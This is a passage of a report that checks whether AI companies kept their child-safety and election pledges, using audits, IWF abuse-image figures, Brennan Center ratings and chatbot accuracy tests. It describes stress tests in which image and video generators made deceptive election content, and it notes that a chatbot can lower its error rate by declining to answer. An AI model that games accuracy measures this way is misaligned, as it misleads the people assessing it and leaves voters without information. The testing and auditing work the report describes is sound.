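The signatories' two platforms averaged 60.5% and the others 61.5%, which is not a meaningful difference. The best and worst results both came from companies outside the pledge. The researchers wrote for the Social Science Research Council that adult accounts on Snapchat could find and message teenagers without restriction.

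Instagram's 66% isn't comparable with its 64% in 2025 because the second audit counted a feature as a failure if it was too hard to find. Instagram is supposed to ask users to reconsider an abusive comment, but in both audits a test account sent abuse to another teenager's account without any warning.

### The trend in AI-generated abuse images

The IWF's figures come closest to measuring the outcome the pledges are meant to improve. In 2025 it identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before (Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). Two months before publishing that figure, it had announced a 26,362% rise in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). The two figures don't conflict, because the 26,362% rise counts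 only videos.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | about 265 times as many |
| AI still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | about −35% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |

The 2024 figures for images and videos were calculated from the percentages the IWF published, with still images counted as the total minus videos. Still images appear to have fallen, but offenders may have moved to video tools, which improved greatly, so the fall doesn't mean that the problem shrank. Videos can also be more severe. According to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 65% of the AI videos fell into the worst category in British law, compared with 43% of other abuse videos.

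The last row comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). A report can contain one image or hundreds, so the number of reports can more than double while the number of files grows slowly.

The available figures for 2026 also show an increase. Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, received 420 reports in the first half of the year from children who believed someone had faked sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images were made with ordinary editing software, as CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes, so this is not strictly a count of AI images. Part of the rise may also be because more children have heard of the service.

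None of these trends shows whether signatories kept their promises. The IWF's totals don't identify which company's model made each image, and they could rise even if every signatory kept every promise from now on. Offenders adapt models that they can download and run on their own computers, where a developer can't add a filter or see a prompt. A model that a company released before signing may stay in use for years, and other images come from tools whose makers never signed.

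A fall in the number of images the IWF finds wouldn't show that the signatories kept their pledges either, because offenders might have moved to private channels or the IWF might have spent less time searching. To connect the trend to the pledges, analysts would need to record which tool made each image, where they can tell, and publish the totals by developer. Provenance signals could help identify the tool, although offenders have a strong incentive to remove them.

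### Do signatories do better?

The available evidence doesn't show that companies that signed the pledges do better on child safety than companies that didn't. The four-platform audit found no difference between the two groups. Australia's regulator found gaps in hash matching in both. The worst documented output came from xAI, which had not signed, but nobody has a comparable sample from a signatory.

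The companion-chatbot makers with the weakest safeguards in Australia's inquiry had not signed the pledge, which is some evidence in the signatories' favour. But those makers are also much smaller than Google or Meta, and size alone could explain the difference. Companies that already took child safety seriously may also have been more willing to sign, so signatories could have better records even if the pledge changed nothing.

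For a fair comparison, legally protected testers would give the same requests to signatories' and non-signatories' image models and publish the failure rate for each. Britain's legal defence for testing could make this possible if ministers issue the regulations and require testers to publish their results.

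## Election pledges: what signatories reported and what lapsed

The signatories of the Munich election accord promised to be open with the public about how they dealt with deceptive AI content, but the accord set no format or timetable for this. In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, rated all 27 signatories on all eight commitments, using only what the companies had said about themselves.

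### Three chances to report

The signatories' first chance to report came in May 2024, when Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask them what they had done. He had just told reporters it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). The second was the accord's website, which published company updates covering February to September 2024. In December 2024 the Center emailed every signatory to ask for any new updates.

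The Center rated each report on each commitment. "Met" required specific actions that covered most of the examples in the accord. "Partially met" usually meant that a company had named a broad initiative without saying what it did. The lowest rating covered both commitments a company had not met and those it had not mentioned, so, like a zero from Wang and colleagues, it does not prove that the company broke its promise.

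The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) treated a commitment as "not applicable" if the company said so or had no reasonable way to carry it out through its products. For example, the chip designer Arm was not expected to write a policy on deepfakes. The Center also assumed good faith and accepted every company claim as true.

Each company's final score on a commitment is the best of its ratings from the three occasions. This is generous, because a company that answered Warner well in May and then went silent keeps full marks. The scores therefore can't show whether companies kept up their efforts until the US election in November.

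### What the ratings add up to

The Center published every rating but no overall total. The table adds up the final scores from the full Brennan Center (2025) spreadsheet.

| Commitment | Met | Partially met | Not met or no information | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology to reduce the risk | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Assessing models | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Detecting deceptive content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
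| Addressing what they detect | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Resilience across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Openness with the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Work with civil society and academics | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| All eight | 75 | 59 | 62 | 20 |

Companies met 38% of the applicable commitments, partially met 30%, and did not meet or did not mention 32%. If each partial rating counted as half a point, the average would be 53%.

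Google and OpenAI met all eight commitments; ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok met six each; and X met one. Five signatories (NetApp, Zefr, Nota, and Microsoft's GitHub and LinkedIn) account for 35 of the 62 lowest ratings, so the overall average is a poor guide to the companies whose products most voters use. The method also favors large companies, because it scores letters and they have policy staff who can write long ones.

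Openness with the public has the lowest success rate, at six of the 23 companies it applied to (26%). This result deserves more weight than the others because openness has to be publicly visible, whereas a company can test its models for election risks without telling anyone.

The "not applicable" rule was harder to apply evenly. The Center excused the security company Gen from detecting deceptive content but not from addressing it, and did the reverse for two other security companies, McAfee and Trend Micro. NetApp, which sells data storage, got no exemptions and scored "not met" on everything, including deepfake policies, which the Center did not require of Arm.

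### Checking the headline figures

| The Center's figure | Recount from its ratings and the published replies |
|---|---|
| 85% of companies answered Warner | 22 of 26 (85%) if LinkedIn and GitHub count separately from Microsoft; 20 of 24 (83%) if they don't |
| Fewer than half posted a website update | 14 of 27 (52%) if they count separately; 12 of 25 (48%) if they don't |
| Twelve companies replied to the Center | 11 signatories sent a reply |
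| Reports addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments on average | About 66%, but only of the commitments that applied, in reports that companies actually filed |

The Center's first two figures depend on counting Microsoft's subsidiaries in different ways. The 85% figure requires counting them as separate companies, while the website figure falls below half only if they are counted as part of Microsoft. The difference is small, but "fewer than half" sounds worse than "just over half".

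Sen. Mark Warner's office sent 24 letters but did not send one to Zefr. The office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024) lists 20 replies and names Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota as the companies that did not reply. Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) counted 19 replies, perhaps because one arrived late.

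The twelfth reply to the Center could be LinkedIn's, since Microsoft's email mentions it. It could also be Palantir's, which is in the published file although the company never signed the accord. Either way, fewer than half of the signatories replied.

The 66.4% average is the figure most likely to mislead, mainly because it leaves out every report that a company never filed. If those reports count as zero, companies earned at least a partial rating on only about 41% of what they had the chance to report. The Center also describes the 66.4% as a share of "the total eight commitments" and says companies overlooked 2.5 of them, but the remaining 33.6% of eight would be 2.7. Excluding inapplicable commitments makes the numbers fit, because it leaves an average of 7.4 commitments per report.

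### One weak answer and one strong one

The Center published the emails it received, so readers can rate the answers themselves. The file opens with Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025). It describes data encryption, a security certificate, memberships of industry bodies and tests of Amazon's Nova models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but does not mention elections.

Amazon still deserves credit on technology. It said that it builds invisible watermarks into the pictures and videos its models generate, and these work the same way on election content as on anything else. Its memberships support a partial rating on industry resilience, and perhaps on work with outside experts. But testing a model for help with weapons doesn't meet the accord's commitment on assessing models, which concerns the risk of deceptive election content. A strict reader would give one "met", two "partially met"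 and five "not met".

The Center rated Amazon "met" on the commitment to assess models, although Amazon's letter contained nothing about elections. It rated Microsoft "not met" on the same commitment because Microsoft had not mentioned risk evaluations. Inflection's only report covered the White House commitments one by one and left out the accord, but the Center still rated it "met" on one accord commitment and "partially met" on six. The Center is partly responsible for the confusion because it asked these companies about both pledges in one email.

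OpenAI's reply is much better because it contains numbers that relate to voters. In the month before the US election, roughly one million ChatGPT responses sent people to CanIVote.org, a voting information site. On election day and the day after, about two million responses told people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press. OpenAI also estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the election.

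These figures show that the measures were in place, and "met" is a fair rating for public awareness. But they can't show how well the measures worked. One million referrals could be excellent or poor, depending on whether people asked one million questions about voting or ten million. OpenAI reported neither that number nor how many requests for pictures of politicians got through.

Google's email shows a flaw in rating each report separately. The Center rated Google's website update "partially met" on public awareness. It then rated the email "met", although all Google wrote there about the accord was that the Center already had the update. The error did not change Google's final score, because Google's letter to Warner had already earned full marks with details such as €25 million for media literacy.

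In May 2024, Dave Leichtman of Microsoft told CyberScoop that the proof would come after the election, when he hoped the Brennan Center would agree that the companies had done a good job. The Center later gave Microsoft a good score but concluded that voluntary commitments can't replace regulation. It recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society.

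### Whether the accord outlived 2024

A pledge with a date in its title may expire. Anyone scoring it later has to find out whether the companies renewed it, and companies seldom announce that they have let a pledge lapse.

The evidence suggests that the accord lapsed after the 2024 elections. Its text refers to "2024 elections", and the Munich Security Conference text speaks of protecting elections during "this exceptional year". Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) reported in February 2025 that the one-year term was ending. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* page covers nothing after September 2024. In June 2026, civil society organisations asked companies to commit to the accord for "Future Elections" in Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026), which they would be unlikely to ask if the companies had already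 done so.

The accord most likely lapsed in early 2025, since no one seems to have announced a renewal. Warner still cited it in March 2026 as one of the few meaningful protections before that year's midterm elections, but he used its 2024 title and asked for new commitments in the same letter.

A company that dropped an election safeguard in 2026 therefore did not break the accord. It may have broken a promise of its own, so company promises need a separate score from the accord. Just Security also warned that an expiry leaves a gap, because earlier time-limited election measures had missed critical parts of the process that fell outside their dates.

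### What companies promised for the 2026 midterms

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares what the main companies had published by 10 June. Several companies issued their 2024 election statements after that date in 2024, so some may have published more before November 2026.

| Company | Published for 2026 | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
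| OpenAI | Voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and results from the Associated Press; watermarks and metadata on generated media; no political advertising; security tools for makers of voting systems | Which uses by political campaigns it allows |
| Anthropic | Banners that send users to Democracy Works' voting site; software to catch misuse; tests of how its models respond to election requests | Makes no pictures, video or audio, so has no media to label |
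| Google | Links to official information; watermarks; a YouTube tool that detects politicians' likenesses | How it stops people from making deceptive content with its own image and video tools |
| Meta | Labels for AI-generated advertisements and posts; extra account security for public figures | Any safeguards for its chatbot or its Llama models |
| Microsoft | Nothing new | Whether its 2024 promises still apply |
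| xAI | No clear election policy | Everything |

Among the smaller companies, ElevenLabs, Mistral and Snap all had policies that dealt with elections specifically.

Some of these promises would be hard to score as written. OpenAI's statement bans "scaled campaign messaging" and seems to allow other campaign work, but its formal usage policy bans any use for political campaigning. An assessor should hold OpenAI to the formal policy until the company changes it, because its users agree to that text.

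Some pledges were also not new. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms*, OpenAI had announced its watermarking partnership a week before it included the partnership in its election plan, so a tally of promises should count it only once. The arrangement with the Associated Press to share election data was new.

### What had gone since 2024

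Companies rarely mention in a new statement which features they have dropped, so the way to find lapsed features is to try each one on the old list. Bernard's comparison found several.

- Perplexity, an AI search company, opened an election information hub in November 2024. It was no longer active in June 2026.
- Google's election page still mentioned a "Double check" button, which lets users compare a Gemini answer with search results. Google appears to have retired it.
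- Google told the Center in January 2025 that it had restricted the election questions Gemini would answer. In a quick test in 2026, Bernard found that Gemini and Google's AI search mode now answered them, although ordinary search still left out AI-generated text.

The change to Gemini matters most, because Google had reported that restriction as a way of keeping its accord commitments. Lifting it isn't necessarily a setback, since a chatbot that refuses to explain how to register to vote avoids giving wrong answers but doesn't help voters. OpenAI and Anthropic now count refusals to discuss political topics against their models when they measure bias. But Google replaced a safeguard that was easy to check with one that depends on Gemini's answers being accurate.

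One signatory, True Media, which offered free deepfake detection to journalists and officials, ceased operations on 14 January 2025. Microsoft had cited its partnership with True Media in its reports on the accord. True Media released its technology for others to use, so the tool may still be in use, but a company that relied on it would need to show what it uses now.

OpenAI's old promise to refuse requests for pictures of politicians also needs to be retested, because neither Bernard nor CyberScoop mentions it in describing the 2026 plan. The omission doesn't show that OpenAI dropped the promise.

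### Warner's second round of letters

On 16 March 2026, Sen. Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies, which his office lists in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*. Nine had signed the accord: Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap and TikTok. The other eight were Bluesky, Canva, Cohere, Midjourney, Pinterest, Reddit, Synthesia and xAI.

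The letter from Warner (2026) lists six measures for companies that make AI or editing tools and ten for platforms. Toolmakers should attach visible watermarks and metadata to what their products generate, and require the same of anyone who resells those products. They should also give journalists a fast way to check suspicious recordings. Platforms should check uploads for watermarks and metadata, find fakes that lack them, and keep a public database of election-related fakes that broke their rules.

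Two of Warner's 2026 requests concern problems he had raised in 2024. After reading the first set of replies, he said that few companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and that companies had no robust system for sharing information about harmful content. The repeated requests suggest that he did not think the accord had fixed these problems.

Warner's 2026 letters are less useful than his 2024 ones for judging whether companies followed through. In 2024 he asked for specific answers, and his office could list which companies sent them. In 2026 he "strongly" encouraged the companies to act and said he would welcome a public commitment, but he set no deadline and didn't ask them to report back. By June, four of the 17 companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) had published election statements for 2026. These are the closest thing to answers, but Bernard doesn't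 describe any of them as a reply to Warner, and the companies may have planned them anyway.

### Whether the quiet of 2024 excuses the gaps

The companies can argue in their defence that AI did little harm to the elections. The Center accepts that there is no direct evidence of AI-generated disinformation changing the result of a major election. Warner also wrote in his 2026 letter that the malicious uses in 2024 largely failed to affect the elections in a meaningful way. If so, NetApp's failure to send a report may seem minor.

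Romania complicates this defence. According to Just Security, its Constitutional Court cited the extensive use of AI as part of its reason for annulling the presidential election over Russian interference. The ruling doesn't prove that AI changed votes.

The Center replies that counting changed election results misses a slower harm, which is that deepfake robocalls and false chatbot answers make people less able to trust what they see and hear. This is plausible, but the Center gives examples and no measurement. It is easier to defend Warner's reply that the tools have improved enormously since 2024, so a quiet election then is weak evidence about the next one.

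Another problem with the defence is that an election can go smoothly whether or not the companies took the steps they promised. Attackers may have been clumsy, or voters hard to fool. The safeguards may also have worked, which would be a reason to keep them. OpenAI's refusal of 250,000 image requests hints that they did, but many of the people asking probably wanted the picture as a joke, and anyone determined to fake a candidate could have tried another tool.

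## Testing election safeguards

Anyone with an ordinary account can test three promises AI companies have made about elections: to point voters to a trusted source of voting information, to label AI-made media, and to refuse to make deceptive pictures. Outsiders have tested the first promise most. It comes from the companies' own announcements, since the Munich accord covers only sound and pictures.

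### The 2024 tests and the missing links

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts to rate five models' answers to voters' questions. The models were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral.

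Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that most raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate and that the experts marked more than a third as incomplete or harmful. Llama 2 wrongly claimed that Californians can vote by text message. Four of the five models told Nevadans that registration closes weeks before Election Day, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019 (Fortune, 2024). AI Democracy Projects (2024) argued that many small mistakes like these could frustrate people into not voting, but the test didn't measure whether this happened.

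The technology policy nonprofit CDT (2024) found similar problems that July when it asked five models 77 questions about voting with a disability. Of the answers, 61% had at least one deficiency, and more than a third contained incorrect information, ranging from broken web links to wrong registration deadlines.

These tests measured accuracy, but OpenAI and Anthropic had made narrower promises. In January 2024, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would direct people with certain procedural questions to CanIVote.org. In February, Anthropic announced that Claude would send voters to TurboVote.org within "the next few weeks". In March, Proof News put six questions to the public versions of four chatbots to see whether they did what their makers had announced. It published the results in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

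| Chatbot | Announced safeguard | Result on six questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Link to CanIVote.org | No link to it |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Link to TurboVote.org | No link to it |
| Gemini | Restrict which election questions it answers | Suggested a Google search each time |
| Meta AI | Direct people to authoritative information | Linked to a USA.gov page each time |

Six questions are too few to calculate a reliable rate, but they were an easy test. The companies had already seen all six, and OpenAI had used one, "Where do I vote?", as an example of a question that would trigger the link. Anthropic said "a couple of bugs" had delayed its launch, and OpenAI did not respond. Anthropic had given only a loose date, so it is fairer to call its pledge late than broken.

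Gemini and Meta AI responded as their makers had promised, but their safe stock replies gave voters very little information. ChatGPT and Claude left out the promised links but were more informative. Both correctly explained that Texas bans clothing promoting a candidate near a polling place, which their models had got wrong in January.

### Which version of a chatbot to test

Fortune reported that Meta called the January 2024 results "meaningless" because the testers had reached its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send questions directly to a model. A company's own chatbot can add instructions, filters and links that the API lacks, so the same model may answer a voter's question differently in the chatbot than through the API.

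Google made a similar objection, and Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and perhaps the API later. The testers reasonably replied in the Las Vegas Sun that many other products voters might use are built on these APIs. They also found that GPT-4 was wrong about 19% of the time and never referred anyone to CanIVote.org.

The March retest partly supported the companies, because the public versions of Gemini and Meta AI avoided the errors their models had made through the API. But the links OpenAI and Anthropic had promised were missing from their public chatbots too.

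The same dispute arose before the 2026 midterms, when the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found more errors in Claude's voting answers than in ChatGPT's. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. NPR reported both statements in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026).

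Another 2026 test helps somewhat with this dispute. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation. They reached five through an API and tested Meta's by hand because Meta offered no comparable interface. They acknowledge that voters might have seen different answers in the companies' apps, and that their results may not fully reflect OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with Democracy Works.

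GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both tested through the API, but 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude's. Missing safeguards could have lowered both scores, but the choice of interface alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Meta's model, the only one tested in its consumer version, scored lowest at 61%.

The right version to test depends on the promise. Anthropic's partnership puts voting information into conversations on Claude.ai, so a missing link in an API answer doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise. But a developer building a voter-information app on Claude needs to know how the API performs. Testers could settle most of the argument by sending the same questions to Claude.ai and the API on the same day and publishing the differences.

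### Error rates from 0% to 36%

Tests in 2026 produced very different error rates, mainly because they used different questions and counted different things as errors. *AI and Elections* (2026), from the nonprofit States United, found no factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a much worse result from the company Forum AI. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the nonprofit's October results.

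| Test | Election questions | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February | Registration, dates, polling places, candidates and counting, mostly in three states | A factual claim that proved wrong | 0% of 402 answers |
| Forum AI, published in May | Elections, within a wider set of 3,100 news questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | Fifteen voting questions in each of ten states, in English | Wrong or outdated information | 12%, with another 16% incomplete |
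| Gardner, October | Voting logistics | A stated fact that was wrong or outdated | 13.9% |

States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds. The first, in autumn 2025, found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's, and the second found none. The drop is encouraging, but the first round covered six states and the second mostly three, so the results aren't directly comparable.

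From about 2 February 2026, Google often replaced its written summary of an election topic with a bare list of links. All 79 answers that States United collected through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing were bare lists. A list of links can't state the wrong deadline, so these answers lowered Google's error rate without giving voters any information. ChatGPT continued to write full answers and also made no factual errors, so some of the improvement was probably real.

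When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, its answer included accuracy and making search more "monetizable" as reasons. That answer isn't a statement from Google, and a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any information about the company's decisions.

An answer without factual errors can still be inadequate. In the same round, 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor omitted at least one declared candidate. De la Fuente and colleagues put answers in a separate "incomplete" category if the main point was right but they left out something, such as a required step, that could cause a person to lose their vote. Checking for such omissions is stricter than looking only for false statements, and more useful to voters.

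The researchers also deliberately made the test hard by choosing states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or a history of election disputes. For Arizona, every model except Gemini gave the old deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, which was five business days after Election Day. The 2026 deadline was five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so a voter who followed the old rule could have planned to fix the problem on the 10th, two days too late. An error like that matters more than a mistake in a candidate's biography, but an error rate counts them equally.

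The models did worse in Spanish, where 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Most of the gap came from omissions. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model, state and language. A model can answer the same question differently the next time, so small differences between models mean little.

Forum AI's figures are harder to interpret. Besides the 36% error rate, it reported that election answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". An answer with the right date but a poor source would fail this combined test, as would one with the wrong date. The 36% figure is better for judging accuracy, although it covers questions about election news as well as how to vote.

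Innovating for the Public Good's test was by far the largest, with 151,872 answers from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini and two Google search features. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which makes them closer to what people type than questions written by experts. But the 13.9% figure comes from an October sample of answers about voting logistics, not from all 151,872 answers.

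The nonprofit judged that 5.9% of the answers in that sample could mislead a voter, for instance by making them miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. This suggests that fewer than half of the faulty answers were likely to do practical harm. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three voting answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Four months earlier, De la Fuente and colleagues had also found ChatGPT more accurate than Claude on different questions, which makes that part of the ranking more believable.

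Testers have also checked how chatbots handle false claims about politics. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR also compared them with traditional search engines, a sensible baseline because voters who give up on chatbots will probably use search instead. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models refuted 91% of misleading election prompts in English. They warn that this may be a best case, because journalists had already debunked many of the claims. The models did worse on vaguer subjects such as "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots.

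### How a chatbot can look accurate by not answering

The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county and checked, among other things, whether each guide named the right congressional district. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reported that 48% of the more than 3,000 guides named no district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one.

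The two percentages have different denominators. Out of every 100 guides, 48 named no district. Of the 52 that did, about 11 (22%) were wrong and about 41 were right.

| Result | Share of all guides |
|---|---|
| No district named | 48% |
| Wrong district | About 11% |
| Right district | About 41% |

The Post's results can therefore be reported accurately in three ways: chatbots were wrong 11% of the time, they were wrong 22% of the time when they answered, or they failed to give the right district 59% of the time. However, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) says chatbots got basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent". This is a mistake, because 48% is the share of guides that gave no district.

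Non-answers also distort comparisons between chatbots. Claude and Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. The invented figures below show how non-answers can reverse a ranking.

| For 100 addresses | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right district | 78 | 14 |
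| Wrong district | 22 | 6 |
| No district | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong, as a share of all addresses | 22% | 6% |
| Wrong, as a share of districts named | 22% | 30% |

Chatbot B has the lower error rate across all addresses, but it is wrong more often when it names a district, and it gives far fewer voters the right district. A company could lower its chatbot's error rate across all addresses by programming it to answer less often.

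Innovating for the Public Good found that the products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A count of false statements would miss this difference. The error rate also depends on whether non-answers are included in the denominator. If 14% of the responses behind the 13.9% error rate were non-answers, the rate among actual answers would be about 16%.

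A chatbot that doesn't know someone's polling place should send them to the official lookup tool, so testers should count a refusal with an official link separately from a refusal that offers no other help. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers to the polling place question, but in only 33.6% of its answers to all other questions.

### A kept promise and a wrong answer

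Schaul and Duncan reported that by the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT and Claude were adding a link to a trusted partner's website below their answers to many election questions. So the safeguard that Proof News couldn't find in March 2024 was at least partly in place. The Post didn't report how often the link appeared, which an assessor would need to know to score the promise properly.

The chatbots still gave wrong answers above the links. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Claude said two people running for state offices were candidates for the US Senate in Wyoming. General warnings that an answer might be wrong often came at the end, after hundreds of words of confident detail. Jevin West, who co-founded a misinformation research centre at the University of Washington, called the partner links a step in the right direction but said disclaimers have limited effect.

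For each question, a tester should record whether the promised link appeared and whether the answer was correct. A company keeps its promise if the link appears, even when the answer is wrong, and breaks it if the link is missing, even when the answer is right and the voter probably comes to no harm. The promise does not help voters who trust the answer and ignore the link, though OpenAI and Anthropic can fairly say they never promised perfect answers.

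The companies gave the Post these replies:

- **Amazon** said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. It said Alexa is designed to use established sources such as the Associated Press, "not AI-generated databases".
- **Anthropic** said it had tested its models under pressure and strengthened their safeguards, and cited its Democracy Works partnership.
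- **Google** said its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims against trusted data.
- **Microsoft** said it was looking into the results and was committed to accurate election information in Copilot.
- **OpenAI** said it fixes problems when it learns of them. It also cited a Democracy Works partnership and said that ChatGPT search shows its sources so that people can judge them.
- **Perplexity** declined to comment, and **SpaceXAI** did not respond.

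Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, which also has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity. The published results don't seem to favour any of the three companies, since Alexa+ was among the worst performers and the article explains why ChatGPT and Perplexity had few errors.

OpenAI's point about sources is only partly reassuring. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, citing a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. A voter who checked that site at the time would have found the same wrong district. The man who runs the site called it a "small beta site" and has since corrected the error.

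OpenAI and Amazon also appeared to change how their chatbots handle voter-guide requests after the Post contacted them. This is good for voters, but anyone repeating the test should use new addresses and wording.

### Labels on AI-made pictures and videos

To test whether a platform labels AI-made media, a tester can post files known to be AI-generated and count how many get a label. To find out who is responsible for a missing label, the tester checks the file for a provenance signal before posting it, views the post from another account, then downloads the file and checks again. If the original had no signal, the AI tool is at fault. If the signal disappeared after posting, the platform removed it. If the signal survived but viewers saw no label, the platform didn't use it.

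The Washington Post tried a version of this in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025). It used a video made with OpenAI's Sora that carried Content Credentials, a widely used form of provenance metadata. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people would miss it. The metadata was intact when the Post uploaded the file, so the failure was the platforms'. Because the Post tested only one video, its results don't show how often each platform misses AI content.

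Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, used a much larger sample that year for *Tech platforms promised to label AI content*. It posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several platforms, which correctly labeled only about 30% of them. Neither test focused on elections, but a platform that fails to label an ordinary AI video is unlikely to do much better with one about a candidate.

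The Munich accord had probably lapsed before either test, so assessors should compare the results with each platform's own labelling policy. They should count a label as working only if an ordinary viewer would notice it.

Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI to make ads and didn't tell viewers. Those advertisers may have broken a state law or a platform's rules, but the ads alone don't show that an AI company or platform broke a pledge. A television ad, for example, isn't evidence of how a social media company labels ads. To establish that a platform broke a pledge, an investigator would need to know whether it had promised to detect such ads or require disclosure, and what it did with the ad in question.

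### Requests for deceptive pictures

In *Fake Image Factories* (March 2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 election-related prompts on each of four image generators: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The tools produced deceptive images in 41% of the 160 tests. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%.

ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator refused all the prompts for pictures of candidates, but they refused fewer of the prompts for scenes of election fraud, such as ballots in a bin. OpenAI had promised to decline requests for images of real people, including candidates, and it kept that promise on the candidate prompts. Images of fraud could still mislead voters without showing a recognizable person.

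OpenAI said at the time that it was working to prevent abuse of its tools. Stability AI said it had just updated its policies to ban creating disinformation, and Midjourney's founder said election-related updates were coming soon.

Video tools raise the same problem. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked Sora for videos based on 20 false claims and got convincing ones for 16 of them. One showed an election official in Moldova destroying ballots. Most of the claims had nothing to do with elections, so the result doesn't measure how often Sora fails on election content. But the Moldovan video is the kind of content whose risks the Munich signatories had promised to reduce.

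These tests give a failure rate, unlike OpenAI's count of ChatGPT's refusals to make pictures of politicians. A fair test would also include harmless requests, such as one for a drawing of people queuing to vote, because otherwise a generator that refused every election request would get a perfect score.

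## Self-harm promises: from announcement to release

Companies usually promise new safeguards for people in crisis before they have finished building them. Before testing a safeguard, an assessor has to establish when the company first mentioned it, how firmly the company committed to it, whether it set a deadline, and what it eventually released and to whom. OpenAI is a good example to work through because it published a dated post at almost every stage.

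### Five OpenAI features, dated

The wait in this table runs from the first post that described a feature to the day OpenAI began releasing it. OpenAI set a firm deadline for only two of the five features, so a long wait doesn't by itself mean a late release.

| Feature | First raised | Deadline | Released | Wait | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
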